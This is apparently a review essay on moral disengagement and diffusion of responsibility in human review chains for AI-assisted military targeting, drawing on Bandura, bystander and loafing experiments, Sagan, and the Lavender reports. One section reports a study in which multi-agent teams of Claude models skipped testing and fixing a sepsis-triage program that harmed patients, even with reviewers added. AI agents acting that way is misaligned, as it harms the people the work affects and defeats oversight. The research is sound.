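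The studies also differed in when people rated their responsibility. The drone overseers did so after a crash, while Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants did so before they knew the outcome. A targeting officer may approve a folder and never learn who was in the building. An officer who later learns that the strike was a mistake may feel very differently about approving it than they did on the day.

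Repetition could also affect how responsible people feel. The drone overseers saw the AI's help fail after nine situations in which it had left them the right action, while an analyst might confirm hundreds of correct labels before seeing a wrong one. According to Cummings, APACHE's users came to defer to it over years. Tossell's cadets had their adviser for three months, and one of them wrote afterwards, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was," using the course's name for the adviser.

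## Moral disengagement in bureaucratic and automated killing

Nobody died in the experiments on machine advice, so the participants had little to feel guilty about. Bandura's theory of moral disengagement tries to explain how people who kill as part of their job live with what they do. *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) starts from the idea that people usually hold back from cruelty because they expect to condemn themselves for it. But they condemn themselves only if they see the act as cruel and as their own. A soldier who believes that killing civilians is wrong can therefore take part in it without giving up that belief, if he stops seeing the act as cruel or as his own.

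Bandura lists eight ways people do this. Moral justification, euphemistic labels and flattering comparisons change how they see the act, while displacement and diffusion of responsibility make their own part in it seem smaller. People can also disregard the consequences, dehumanize the victims or blame them. In *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (2017), Bandura applied the list to American drone strikes. The slang in the table and the rule for counting the dead come from that article, and the other examples are invented.

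| Mechanism | Example from targeting |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | A commander thinks of a strike only as saving the people whom the rockets would have killed. |
| Euphemistic labels | Staff call the file on a suspect a "baseball card" and a successful strike a "jackpot". |
| Flattering comparison | A planner reflects that the enemy would have shelled the whole town. |
| Displacement of responsibility | An analyst thinks that the software chose the building. |
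| Diffusion of responsibility | A targeting officer thinks that five offices share the decision. |
| Disregard of consequences | Officials count unidentified dead as enemies unless someone proves otherwise. |
| Dehumanization | An analyst follows a phone for weeks and stops thinking of its owner as a person. |
| Blaming the victim | A crew member thinks that the family should not have lived beside a rocket store. |

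Software is most likely to affect displacement and diffusion of responsibility, and disregard of consequences. Bandura thought that justifications, euphemisms and comparisons were more powerful, because they let people take pride in what they do as well as escape guilt. If so, an officer who is convinced that a strike will save lives hardly needs a screen that obscures who chose it. Bandura also differs slightly from Cummings, who placed the buffer in the equipment and disengagement in the mind. Bandura writes that organizations build much of the disengagement into their chains of command.

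The list doesn't separate excuses from good reasons, which is a serious weakness. Destroying a real rocket store may well save lives, and a targeting officer who says that a board makes the final decision is telling the truth. Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, made a similar objection after interviewing 72 people in the British Reaper drone community. He found crews who were absorbed in what they saw and had refused shots that might have killed civilians. Bandura (2017), in *Moral disengagement revisited*, replied that people can be morally engaged in a mission and disengaged from the killing it requires. This may be true of some crews, but it is then hard to imagine a crew that would count against the theory. Bandura can explain a calm crew by disengagement and a distressed one by moral injury, the guilt of having violated one's own convictions.

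A 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues gives firmer evidence that some of the mechanisms change behaviour. Participants supervised people who were solving problems, and could punish poor work with electric shocks, which were fake. Some participants set the strength of the shock alone and others set it jointly with a group. They also heard the people they were supervising described in humane, animal-like or neutral terms. Participants punished more harshly when they shared the decision or heard the animal-like description, and most harshly when they did both. Unlike most of the research on machine advice, this experiment measured what people did to others when they shared responsibility. But being in a group may also have given each person some anonymity, and no machine was involved.

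### Execution teams

The closest evidence on killing divided into small tasks comes from American prisons. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005), in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*, compared three groups of staff in three Southern states: execution teams, who put prisoners to death; support teams, who comforted the condemned and the victims' families; and guards who had no part in executions.

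According to La Nación's *Cómo se enfrentan tareas moralmente reprochables*, Michael Osofsky began the project as a secondary-school student and had completed 246 interviews by 2003. Staff rated their agreement with 19 statements, including that murderers have lost the right to live because of the nature of their crimes and that executions are now carried out in ways that minimize suffering.

Members of the execution teams agreed most with statements that justified executions, disowned responsibility or dehumanized prisoners. Uninvolved guards rejected such statements, and support staff rejected them more firmly. Support staff were closer to executions than the uninvolved guards, so the task people performed seems to have mattered more than how near they were. The Death Penalty Information Center's *New Resource Stanford Psychologists Study Impact of Executions on Prison Staff* is therefore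 not quite right to conclude that disengagement rises as staff get closer to the execution.

*Moral Disengagement in State Executions*, an encyclopedia article by Bandura, describes how a team divides the work of strapping the prisoner down, with one member for each leg, one for each arm and part of the torso, and one for the head. A guard at San Quentin prison in California, who had strapped down legs at 126 executions, said, "I never pulled the trigger." Bandura argues that this division of labour keeps anyone from feeling like the executioner. That is a plausible reading of the guard's remark, but Osofsky and colleagues compared people in different roles, not different ways of dividing the work, so they could not measure how much the division contributed.

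They also cannot rule out that people who already favoured executions were more willing to join the teams, an objection raised in the lecture notes *Moral Disengagement*. Osofsky had earlier interviewed 50 staff connected with death row at Angola, a Louisiana prison. Psychiatric News' *Researcher Enters Minds Of Death-Row Officers* reports that most of them worked there by choice, and that about 67 per cent approved of the death penalty while 25 per cent opposed it. Agreeing that murderers have lost the right to live may simply be an opinion about punishment, which someone could hold for years before taking part in an execution.

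Bandura reports that support staff became more disengaged as they took part in more executions, which suggests that experience matters too. He attributes this to hearing families describe the murders, which would make the execution seem more justified. This explanation doesn't involve splitting the execution into small jobs.

Osofsky also concluded from the Angola interviews that the execution staff had not become dehumanized. They placed a high value on treating prisoners as people, and many felt guilty enough to worry about their own salvation. Eisner (2022), in *Carrying out executions took a secret toll on workers*, interviewed 26 people who had together been involved in more than 200 executions, and most reported serious harm to their mental and physical health. Dividing the work evidently does not protect everyone from distress, though it may still make the work easier to do.

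An aircrew with a planned target is like an execution team, which knows whom it is killing and acts after a court has passed sentence. Analysts and targeting officers are more like jurors, who help decide whether someone should die and leave the killing to others. Bandura writes that jurors in capital cases often see their verdict as dictated by the sentencing instructions, and that they also tell themselves appeal judges will really decide and the execution will probably never happen.

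### Arendt, Bauman, and Kelman and Hamilton

Adolf Eichmann helped to kill millions from behind a desk by organizing the transport of Jews to the Nazi death camps. In *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on his 1961 trial, Hannah Arendt described him as a careerist who talked in clichés and had never really thought about what he was doing. Officials helped one another not to think by following "language rules", which replaced the word "killing" with terms such as "evacuation" and "special treatment". Arendt called this the banality of evil, but she did not accept it as a defence. She argued that because a court tries a person and not a system, Eichmann could not excuse himself by claiming to have been a cog.

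In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that ordinary features of modern organizations had made the genocide possible. Each official performed a small task far from its result, and superiors judged him on how well he did it. He could feel responsible for his paperwork while feeling nothing for the people it sent to their deaths. Everyone could also say that someone else was really responsible, so responsibility became "free-floating" and nobody claimed it.

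This affects how to interpret the experiments on felt responsibility, which mostly asked people how responsible they felt for an outcome. A conscientious targeting officer might feel very responsible for completing the folder on the shed and hardly at all for the people inside. Bandura makes nearly the same distinction, between duty to one's superiors and accountability for the effects of one's actions. He thought the most effective functionaries had a strong sense of duty to their superiors but felt no accountability for the harm they caused.

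In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified three conditions that weaken people's usual inhibitions against violence. Authorization means that a legitimate authority orders, encourages or tacitly approves the violence. Routinization turns the violence into a procedure, with fewer decisions to make and more details to attend to. Dehumanization means that the victims are no longer seen as people to whom moral rules apply. Kelman thought that perpetrators also lose some of their humanity, because they stop making their own judgements.

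Herbert Kelman and the sociologist V. Lee Hamilton applied these ideas to the My Lai massacre in *Crimes of Obedience* (1989). In 1968, American soldiers killed about 500 Vietnamese villagers, mostly women, children and old men. Lieutenant William Calley, who led a platoon there, said he had been following orders. My Lai is a useful check on the bureaucratic argument because the soldiers shot people at close range, which suggests that authorization and dehumanization can be enough to enable killing without the distance created by desks or screens.

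Historians mainly object that many Nazi perpetrators were committed to the killing rather than detached from it. Bettina Stangneth, a philosopher and historian, studied conversations that Eichmann recorded with sympathizers in Argentina in 1957, in which he boasted of his role and regretted that the Nazis had not killed more Jews. German units and their helpers also shot well over a million Jews face to face. In *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), Daniel Goldhagen argued that such men killed because they hated Jews and thought the killing was right. Christopher Browning had studied one of the same units, a police battalion from Hamburg, and put more weight on conformity and deference. The battalion's commander offered to excuse men before their first massacre, and only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once.

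Bandura (1999) accepts Goldhagen's description of the killers and argues that hatred makes disengagement easier. But someone who thinks a killing is right has no guilt to escape, so dividing the work or blaming a superior makes little difference to him. The bureaucratic account is more plausible for people such as railway officials, who moved the victims without deciding to kill them or seeing them die. Bandura thought such intermediaries find it easiest to disengage, which fits Milgram's finding that people rarely refused when someone else gave the shocks.

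### From bureaucracies to autonomous weapons

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue that autonomous weapons share important features with this history. They object to "intensified systematization", in which people become preoccupied with classifying enemies and eliminating them efficiently. In their view, this endangers the targets, who have no chance to show that they have been misclassified, and erodes the judgement of the people doing the killing. They don't object to everything systematic in war, since the laws of war are systematic too.

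Renic and Schwarz's examples include the British campaign in the Boer War, with its weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded, and the coloured triangles that sorted prisoners in Nazi camps. In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers came to see almost anyone in peasant clothing as a potential enemy. Decades later, according to an intelligence source, analysts in the US drone programme called a target a "selector" and stopped using his name. Renic and Schwarz stress that they are comparing processes, and that killing with autonomous weapons is not morally close to genocide.

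"Crimes of Dispassion", by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, predicts that autonomous weapons will intensify the three conditions that Herbert Kelman said weaken moral restraint against violence: authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Operators who can't follow a machine's calculations may treat it as an authority. The paper also expects routine to narrow each person's attention, because programmers, the officers who set the parameters and the operator will each handle only one part of the process. The software will dehumanize people by representing them as patterns in data and deciding who is a threat by how closely each pattern matches a target profile.

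The claim about authority has the least support. Renic and Schwarz rely on research into automation bias, which doesn't show that computers relieve people of guilt. In most of the robot experiments, people obeyed machines less than they obeyed other people. The Vietnam example suggests a different danger. Soldiers there inflated the body count without any targeting software, under commanders who rewarded high numbers. An army that judged officers by how many targets they approved could repeat the mistake even with a very accurate system.

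The argument about classification is stronger, and it applies equally when a person approves each target, because the people in the shed still cannot see or contest the label "rocket store". Renic and Schwarz's *Inhuman-in-the-loop* (2023) extended their concerns to reports of AI targeting in Gaza. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026) likewise argues that some decision-support systems reduce the person to a "nominal input", with no legal or moral reflection.

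### Arkin's case for dispassion

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks robots could save civilians because they "can be designed without emotions that cloud their judgment" (quoted in Renic and Schwarz). A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may fire at an approaching car because waiting could be fatal. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait until the threat is clear, even if waiting gets it destroyed.

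Anger is another reason Arkin gives for using robots in combat. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and angry soldiers were nearly twice as likely to mistreat them. A robot would not take revenge for a dead friend. It could also record what the soldiers around it did, which might deter them from crimes.

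Arkin also argues that people under stress fit new information into the story they already expect. His example is the crew of the Vincennes, who thought the airliner was attacking even though their computer had the correct data. He claims only that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than people do, not that they would be perfect. As a safeguard, he proposes an "ethical governor", software that would check each attack against legal rules and block those that broke them.

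Heller (2025) extends the case in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that fighting with machines will eventually be more humane than fighting with soldiers. Renic and Schwarz themselves cite an analysis that attributes nearly half of the civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan to mistaken identity. A machine that identified people more accurately could prevent many of those casualties, whatever the people using it felt. Some supporters add that autonomous weapons would spare soldiers the moral injury of killing, and so see the distance that worried Cummings as a benefit.

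Renic and Schwarz accept that fear and rage have led soldiers to murder civilians, but they argue that some of the worst killing in history was cold and calculated, and that a machine without emotions would do nothing to prevent it. Emotion can also restrain people. At My Lai, as Bandura recounts, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw a frightened woman carrying a baby, with another child holding on to her. He landed between the villagers and the American troops, told his gunner to fire on the troops if they attacked, and got about a dozen people out. Arkin's robot would not have joined the massacre if its governor worked, but the governor could only have blocked the robot's own attacks.

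Arkin's case is weaker for decision-support systems, because a person who may be frightened or angry still makes the decision. An officer who wants revenge can approve more targets if software supplies a longer list. The ethical governor also differs from most of the targeting software described so far, because it would block attacks instead of proposing them. Dispassionate software may restrain people best by checking for civilians after an officer has chosen a target.

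### Telling disengagement from excuses

Much of the evidence for moral disengagement comes from what people said after they had killed. Bandura cites Nazi camp commandants who claimed that they had only carried out orders, but they said this as prisoners, when they had reason to make excuses. His theory requires disengagement to happen before the killing, because people have to weaken their expected guilt before it can stop them. An officer who says "the software chose it" might have thought so before approving a strike or come up with it after learning who had died, and the claim might also be partly true.

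Researchers could help settle this by questioning officers before their first targeting job and seeing whether those who already displaced responsibility went on to approve more doubtful targets. The nearest existing study compared Americans before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to *Moral Disengagement*, disengagement rose after the attacks, and the rise went with greater support for military force. The comparison avoids the problem that certain people choose to become executioners, but the attacks could have changed both attitudes at once, and supporting a war is very different from killing someone.

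An experiment would provide better evidence. Webber (2014) varied how human insects seemed to participants and then measured participants' willingness to kill them, so the supposed cause at least came before the act. In a military exercise, researchers could give officers identical target folders, some of them wrong, and tell half the officers that software had nominated the targets and the other half that a human analyst had. They would need to ask the officers both how responsible they felt and what they believed about each target, to separate displacement of responsibility from automation bias. If the software group felt less responsible but checked the targets just as carefully and rejected just as many, their weaker sense of responsibility would have had no visible effect on their decisions.

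Before they learn the result of a strike, officers should also record whose decision it was. Someone who takes credit for successful strikes and blames the software for failures is making excuses. Someone who changes their account to suit the audience is probably making excuses too, as Eichmann did when he told his friends in Argentina one thing and the court in Jerusalem another.

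## Why extra reviewers can mean fewer checks

Even an officer who isn't trying to escape guilt may check a target carelessly because four other people will check it too. Psychologists first studied this kind of diffusion of responsibility in civilians deciding whether to call for help.

### Bystanders to an emergency

In 1964 the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched a murder from their apartments without calling the police. The online textbook page *Bystander apathy* explains that much of the story was wrong, but the report led two psychologists to ask whether people fail to act because others are present. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students at New York University discuss college life over an intercom, each alone in a small room. The other voices were recordings, including one of a young man who mentioned that he was prone to seizures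 and later seemed to have one, choking and saying that he was going to die. Only his microphone was on, so the student could not know what the other listeners were doing.

Of the 13 students who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended. So did 62 per cent of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, and 31 per cent of the 13 who thought four others were.

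Darley and Latané also calculated the victim's chance of getting help from anyone. If each of n listeners helps with probability P, at least one of them helps with probability 1 − (1 − P)^n. By the end of the seizure, this probability was about 85 per cent with one, two or five listeners. But help came later with five listeners than with one. After 45 seconds, the chance that someone would have gone for help was about 50 per cent with one listener and zero with five.

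Darley and Latané suggested that listeners held back because they shared the responsibility for helping and any blame for not helping, and because each could suppose that somebody else had already acted. All of these reasons could apply to a reviewer. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the man was all right, so they did not seem indifferent. Darley and Latané thought they were still deciding whether to act. Students in the larger groups also said that the other listeners had not affected what they did, and a targeting officer who says the same about the validation board may be sincerely mistaken.

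The bystander effect depends on the situation. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined data from more than 7,700 participants and found a modest effect overall. It was weaker when the emergency looked dangerous, an attacker was present or helping carried a physical risk. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, when the man was small and thin, 50 per cent of lone participants went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those sitting with somebody else. When he was large, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

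One explanation for the weaker bystander effect in dangerous emergencies is that people recognize the danger quickly and have little doubt about what they are seeing. This offers little reassurance about target folders, because although a strike is extremely dangerous, the mistake behind a wrongful one may be an old database entry that doesn't look urgent.

### Working less hard with a partner

Unlike reviewers, bystanders have not been given a job. Research on social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, is closer to the reviewers' situation because it deals with people who have agreed to do a task. According to *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people loaf more when nobody can tell who contributed what, when the task seems to have little value, when a colleague does it well, and when their own work duplicates someone else's. A common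 explanation is that people try only to the extent that they expect their effort to affect a result they care about.

Someone reviewing the folder about the shed meets most of these conditions. A signature does not show how carefully anyone read the folder, the earlier reviewers are usually right, and a second careful reading of a correct folder changes nothing.

In 2007, Domeinski and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin studied loafing in people who monitor automated systems. They compared participants who thought they were working alone with others who thought a crewmate was checking the same automated process. Those who thought they had a crewmate checked less often and were more likely to miss a failure. But the lone participants did so well that a pair could hardly have done better, so the experiment could not show whether adding a second person helps.

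In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured how many of an automated system's diagnoses people verified alone and in pairs. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes, ordering chemicals and changing coolant while the system diagnosed the state of the reaction chambers. They could verify each of its 144 diagnoses by opening two readings. On average, people verified 112 diagnoses when working alone and 85 when working with a partner. Together, the two partners covered an average of 125 different diagnoses.

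The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and the team concluded that loafing can cancel out the benefit of a second person. That goes a little too far, because an experiment with so few pairs could easily miss a real gain. If partners had worked independently and as hard as people did alone, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. By that measure, loafing wasted about half of what the second person could have added. The trend over time is more worrying, because people with partners verified slightly fewer as the session went on, while lone participants verified slightly more, and a targeting shift lasts much longer than 48 minutes.

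The automation in that experiment never failed. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) also measured how many failures people caught. Participants who expected the researchers to evaluate only their team found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Participants who expected feedback on their own performance did about as well as people working alone, and adding a second person then helped. Whether a partner makes people careless seems to depend on whether anyone will find out who missed what. Investigators may try to find that out after a notorious mistake, but they have little reason to do so for hundreds of strikes that appear to have succeeded.

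### Inspecting after a robot

In the 2023 experiment, the partner was an industrial robot arm called Panda. The 42 student participants searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The images were blurred, and participants had to move a small window over them to see any part clearly. One group worked alone, and the other saw the same images after the robot had apparently inspected them and marked the defects in red. The robot found every defect in the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five.

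People working after the robot found 3.3 of those five defects on average, while people working alone found 4.2. The robot's partners missed about twice as many, 1.7 compared with 0.8.

People working with the robot did not seem to be slacking. Both groups uncovered roughly nine-tenths of each image, took about equally long, and said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people with the robot looked at the boards without taking in what they saw. If so, a commander could not detect the problem by timing reviewers or asking them how responsible they felt. Similarly, in the control-room experiment, people with a partner checked less but reported as much motivation as people working alone.

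The evidence is fairly thin, though. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. People working alone also found unmarked defects from the start, whereas people working with the robot didn't encounter one until near the end. Those working with the robot may have been just as motivated, but out of practice or too trusting of the robot.

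The robot and its partner together also found more of the defects than a person working alone, about 98 per cent compared with about 80 per cent. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and the person found about three more, so the 98 per cent assumes that people left the robot's correct marks in place. Someone who loafs when working with an accurate machine can still be part of a system that does better than a diligent person working alone.

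That is less reassuring for the shed, where the software made the opposite error and marked something that is not there. Panda never marked a sound board as faulty, so the experiment does not show how often people would have removed a false mark.

### The arithmetic of a review chain

Engineers add backup components because independent failures rarely coincide, and the formula for bystanders expresses the same idea. If n reviewers each catch an error with probability p, and they work independently, the chain catches it with probability

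1 − (1 − p)^n

If three reviewers each independently catch 70 per cent of errors, all three miss a given error with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, so the chain catches about 97 per cent. The chain catches fewer if the reviewers loaf, which lowers each one's catch rate, or if they share information, which makes them miss the same errors.

| What the three reviewers do | Each catches | The chain catches |
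|---|---|---|
| Work as carefully as they would alone | 70% | 97% |
| Loaf, and catch a quarter fewer errors | 52.5% | 89% |
| Loaf, and catch half as many errors | 35% | 73% |
| Loaf, and catch fewer than half as many | 30% | 66% |
| Work carefully, but half of all errors lie in a record they all trust | 35% | 49% |

Three reviewers do worse than one careful person only if loafing cuts the share of errors each catches to below about 33 per cent. That would be a much bigger fall than the 25 per cent Cymek measured in 2018. A 25 per cent fall cancels the benefit of a second person only if people working alone already catch about nine errors in ten and so leave a partner little to add. Very large falls are possible, since helping rates among the bystanders fell by almost two-thirds when four others were listening. But for trained staff with an assigned task, loafing seems more likely to reduce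 what extra reviewers add than to make the chain worse than a single person.

Shared errors are more serious than loafing. Three reviewers who each catch 35 per cent of errors because they loaf still catch 73 per cent between them, since they don't all miss the same ones. If they each catch 35 per cent because half the errors lie in a record that all three trust, they catch only 49 per cent together, and a hundred such reviewers could not catch more than 50 per cent. The "rocket store" entry is an error of this kind, as is the out-of-date classification that Just Security discusses in connection with the Minab school strike.

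The formula also requires reviewers to look for the same error, but targeting staff mostly look for different ones. Most of the offices that handle the shed accept the folder's description of it, and the vetting that would test that description is optional. In a chain of five offices, n might be one for the error that matters most here, a wrong description, because only one office checks for it.

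A strike may also go ahead after a reviewer catches an error. The formula assumes that any one reviewer's objection is enough to stop it, but the lawyer can only advise, and a commander can overrule an analyst's doubts.

### Sagan on redundancy

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued that extra people can make a system less safe. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that more guards could increase the risks they were supposed to reduce.

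Sagan's main concern was common-mode error, a fault that disables all the components at once. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* explains it with aircraft engines. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring down the aircraft. Similarly, each new guard might be working for the terrorists. Sagan's other two concerns were shirking, which is much the same as social loafing, and overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), by the design researcher Don Norman, compares overcompensation to driving faster after putting on a seat belt.

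The engine argument applies only partly to targeting, because a careless extra reviewer usually leaves a bad target no worse than it was, whereas a treacherous guard can do enormous damage. But every office that can edit the folder can also add a new mistake. Overcompensation is easier to imagine in targeting. An officer who would never strike the shed based on a nine-year-old entry might still nominate it, expecting the board to reject it if it is wrong. A commander might ask for longer lists for the same reason.

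Sagan also calculated how shirking could outweigh the benefit of extra people. In Cymek and colleagues' summary, if each added person makes individuals about 15 per cent less reliable, two or three people do better than one, but a large enough crew does worse. The calculation is theoretical and does not measure how much real guards or reviewers shirk.

Ghaffarzadegan tested the three concerns in a computer simulation in which officials hired more guards whenever security seemed inadequate. Infiltrators could make security fall as the force grew, which led officials to hire still more guards. Shirking made the force less efficient and worsened the damage from infiltrators. Overcompensation alone did not make the policy backfire. These results show only what follows from the simulation's assumptions, but they fit the table above, where shared errors do more harm than loafing.

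Critics thought Sagan had overstated the danger. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that a larger force also allows new precautions, such as a rule that two people must always be present where one traitor could cause a catastrophe. A small force may not have enough people for that. The much smaller targeting cells that software makes possible may also have too few people for such a rule.

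Norman gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that a smaller group would have been more likely to notice the error. One crash cannot show this, since a smaller or harder-working group would also have missed the error if, for example, all the reviewers relied on the same faulty drawing.

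### Relying on the people before and after

Norman asks whether anyone would take extra trouble over something that several people have already checked and several more will check later. This can make early and late reviewers in a chain rely on each other. When the targeting officer passes on the folder despite doubts about the shed, the board sees a complete folder with no objection and takes this to mean the officer was satisfied, although nobody has resolved the doubts.

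Similarly, bystanders may decide that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The problem is worse when a case reaches the board in a folder, because the board cannot see the officer's face.

The evidence is better for late reviewers than for early ones. Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, argued that people's motivation in a redundant system depends on how reliable they think the rest of it is. Cymek and colleagues describe a later experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers saw that the first made hardly any mistakes, they checked less and less often, and they missed more defects than people who checked alone. The claim that early reviewers also check less rests mostly on analogy with bystanders and with pairs who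 worked at the same time.

A late reviewer has some reason to relax, because earlier reviewers have already removed most of the errors. Suppose that one proposed target in 20 is wrong, and that the first reviewer catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones and rejects none of the others. About one in 64 of the targets that reach the second reviewer will then be wrong. If the second reviewer is just as good, the third will see about one wrong target in 212. The better the early reviewers are, the more pointless the later reviewers' work seems, and the less likely they are to be paying attention when an error does reach them.

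Software can add to the problem if people treat its output as a colleague's check. When software has drawn a yellow box around a truck, an analyst may feel like the second person to look at it. *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, by Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, uses the term "algorithmic loafing" for following a machine's recommendations without thinking them through. This may look the same as automation bias from the outside, but a loafer may have no firm opinion about the machine's answer and just leave the work to the machine.

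The machine may not have made a separate check. A careful reviewer who compares the folder with the national database will find that they agree, because software copied the entry from one to the other. If the software that ranks targets also uses the database, its high ranking for the shed will look like further confirmation. The reviewer may count three sources when all three rely on a single nine-year-old entry. Reviewers who couldn't see one another's conclusions could not defer to each other, but they would all still be looking at that same entry.

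### Teams of AI agents

Diffusion of responsibility can also appear in teams made up only of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave programming tasks to versions of Anthropic's Claude. One task was to build a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Either a single agent built the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight others.

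The teams mostly built programs that missed more sepsis cases than those built by single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. More capable models were not consistently worse in teams. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

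On the sepsis task, the Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it if they did. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, though they explained it much less well on the news task. The 84 per cent may be too high. Another Claude model identified the behaviours from transcripts, already knowing how well each program had performed, which could have biased it even though it had to quote evidence. Trying to fix a dangerous program is also very close to producing a safer one, so some link between the two is unsurprising.

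Adding reviewers did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each agent its own reviewer, having the agents review one another, and having the manager review everything. They then repeated all three arrangements with instructions to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. None of these closed the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any agent's part of it.

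Srinivasan and colleagues define diffusion by behaviour. It occurs when an agent in a team fails to prevent harm that it would have prevented alone, so these agents need not have felt anything. They also acknowledge that keeping to an assigned task can be sensible, because agents that go beyond their instructions can cause harm too. People in a review chain may have equally good reasons for keeping to their own jobs. A weapons specialist who never asks whether the shed holds rockets is not shirking, because checking that is somebody else's job.

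## What drone crews and targeting officers have said

Few people who approve lethal strikes have talked publicly about the work, and most who have did so anonymously. The accounts closest to what Cummings feared come from Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its sister site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets for assassination. In *'Lavender'*, Abraham (2024) reported that a program of that name had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked them so that the air force could bomb them when they were at home with their families.

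According to Abraham, early in the war the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check why the program had marked someone. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that it was a man. The officers knew that the program was wrong in about one case in ten. At 20 seconds each, an officer could approve 50 names in about 17 minutes, and about five would be wrong, or fewer if the check caught any women.

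The two best-known remarks appear in *'The machine did it coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), a Guardian article based on the same six interviews. One officer said, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Another said they had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The longer extract on the news site Ednews shows that these were different people, so neither is on record as expressing both feelings.

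The first remark sounds like displacement of responsibility, since the officer says the machine "did it". But the officer had just said that everyone there had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that a "statistical mechanism" deserved more trust than a grieving soldier. This is close to Arkin's argument for robots without emotions. The officer may have found the work easier because the decision no longer felt personal, which would be a moral buffer, or because the machine's choices seemed fairer than a bereaved colleague's, which would not.

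The officer who felt like a stamp was describing a small contribution, probably accurately. People in Douer and Meyer's experiments could also tell when a machine was doing most of the work. The officer added, "It saved a lot of time", but neither remark shows whether the officer found contributing so little comforting or humiliating.

Some of the pressure came from superiors, who kept demanding more targets, according to officers Abraham quotes. He also quotes an officer who said the protocol was to go ahead without being sure about a target because "statistically it's fine". That officer seems to have believed that someone more senior had already accepted the error rate. If so, the officer was displacing responsibility onto the army's policy at least as much as onto the software.

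### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian in 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack. The IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and commanders to assess the expected harm to civilians before each strike.

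Part of this is compatible with the officers' account, because a directive can require an independent examination while an officer under pressure spends 20 seconds on it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. But the two sides contradict each other on whether Lavender identified suspected fighters. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, notes that nobody can fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

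The military gave a more detailed answer in October 2026, after a documentary repeated and extended the allegations. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports the military's position that AI "has never independently selected targets". The military said that intelligence officers identify the targets, other professionals plan the strikes, and operational commanders decide whether to carry them out. It also said that the film's witnesses usually knew only the first, limited stages of this process.

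That may well be true, and if so, the witnesses overestimated their part in the strikes. But it is not very reassuring about the review chain, because a commander could weigh the expected civilian deaths very carefully and still be relying on somebody's 20-second check.

### Twenty-four more witnesses

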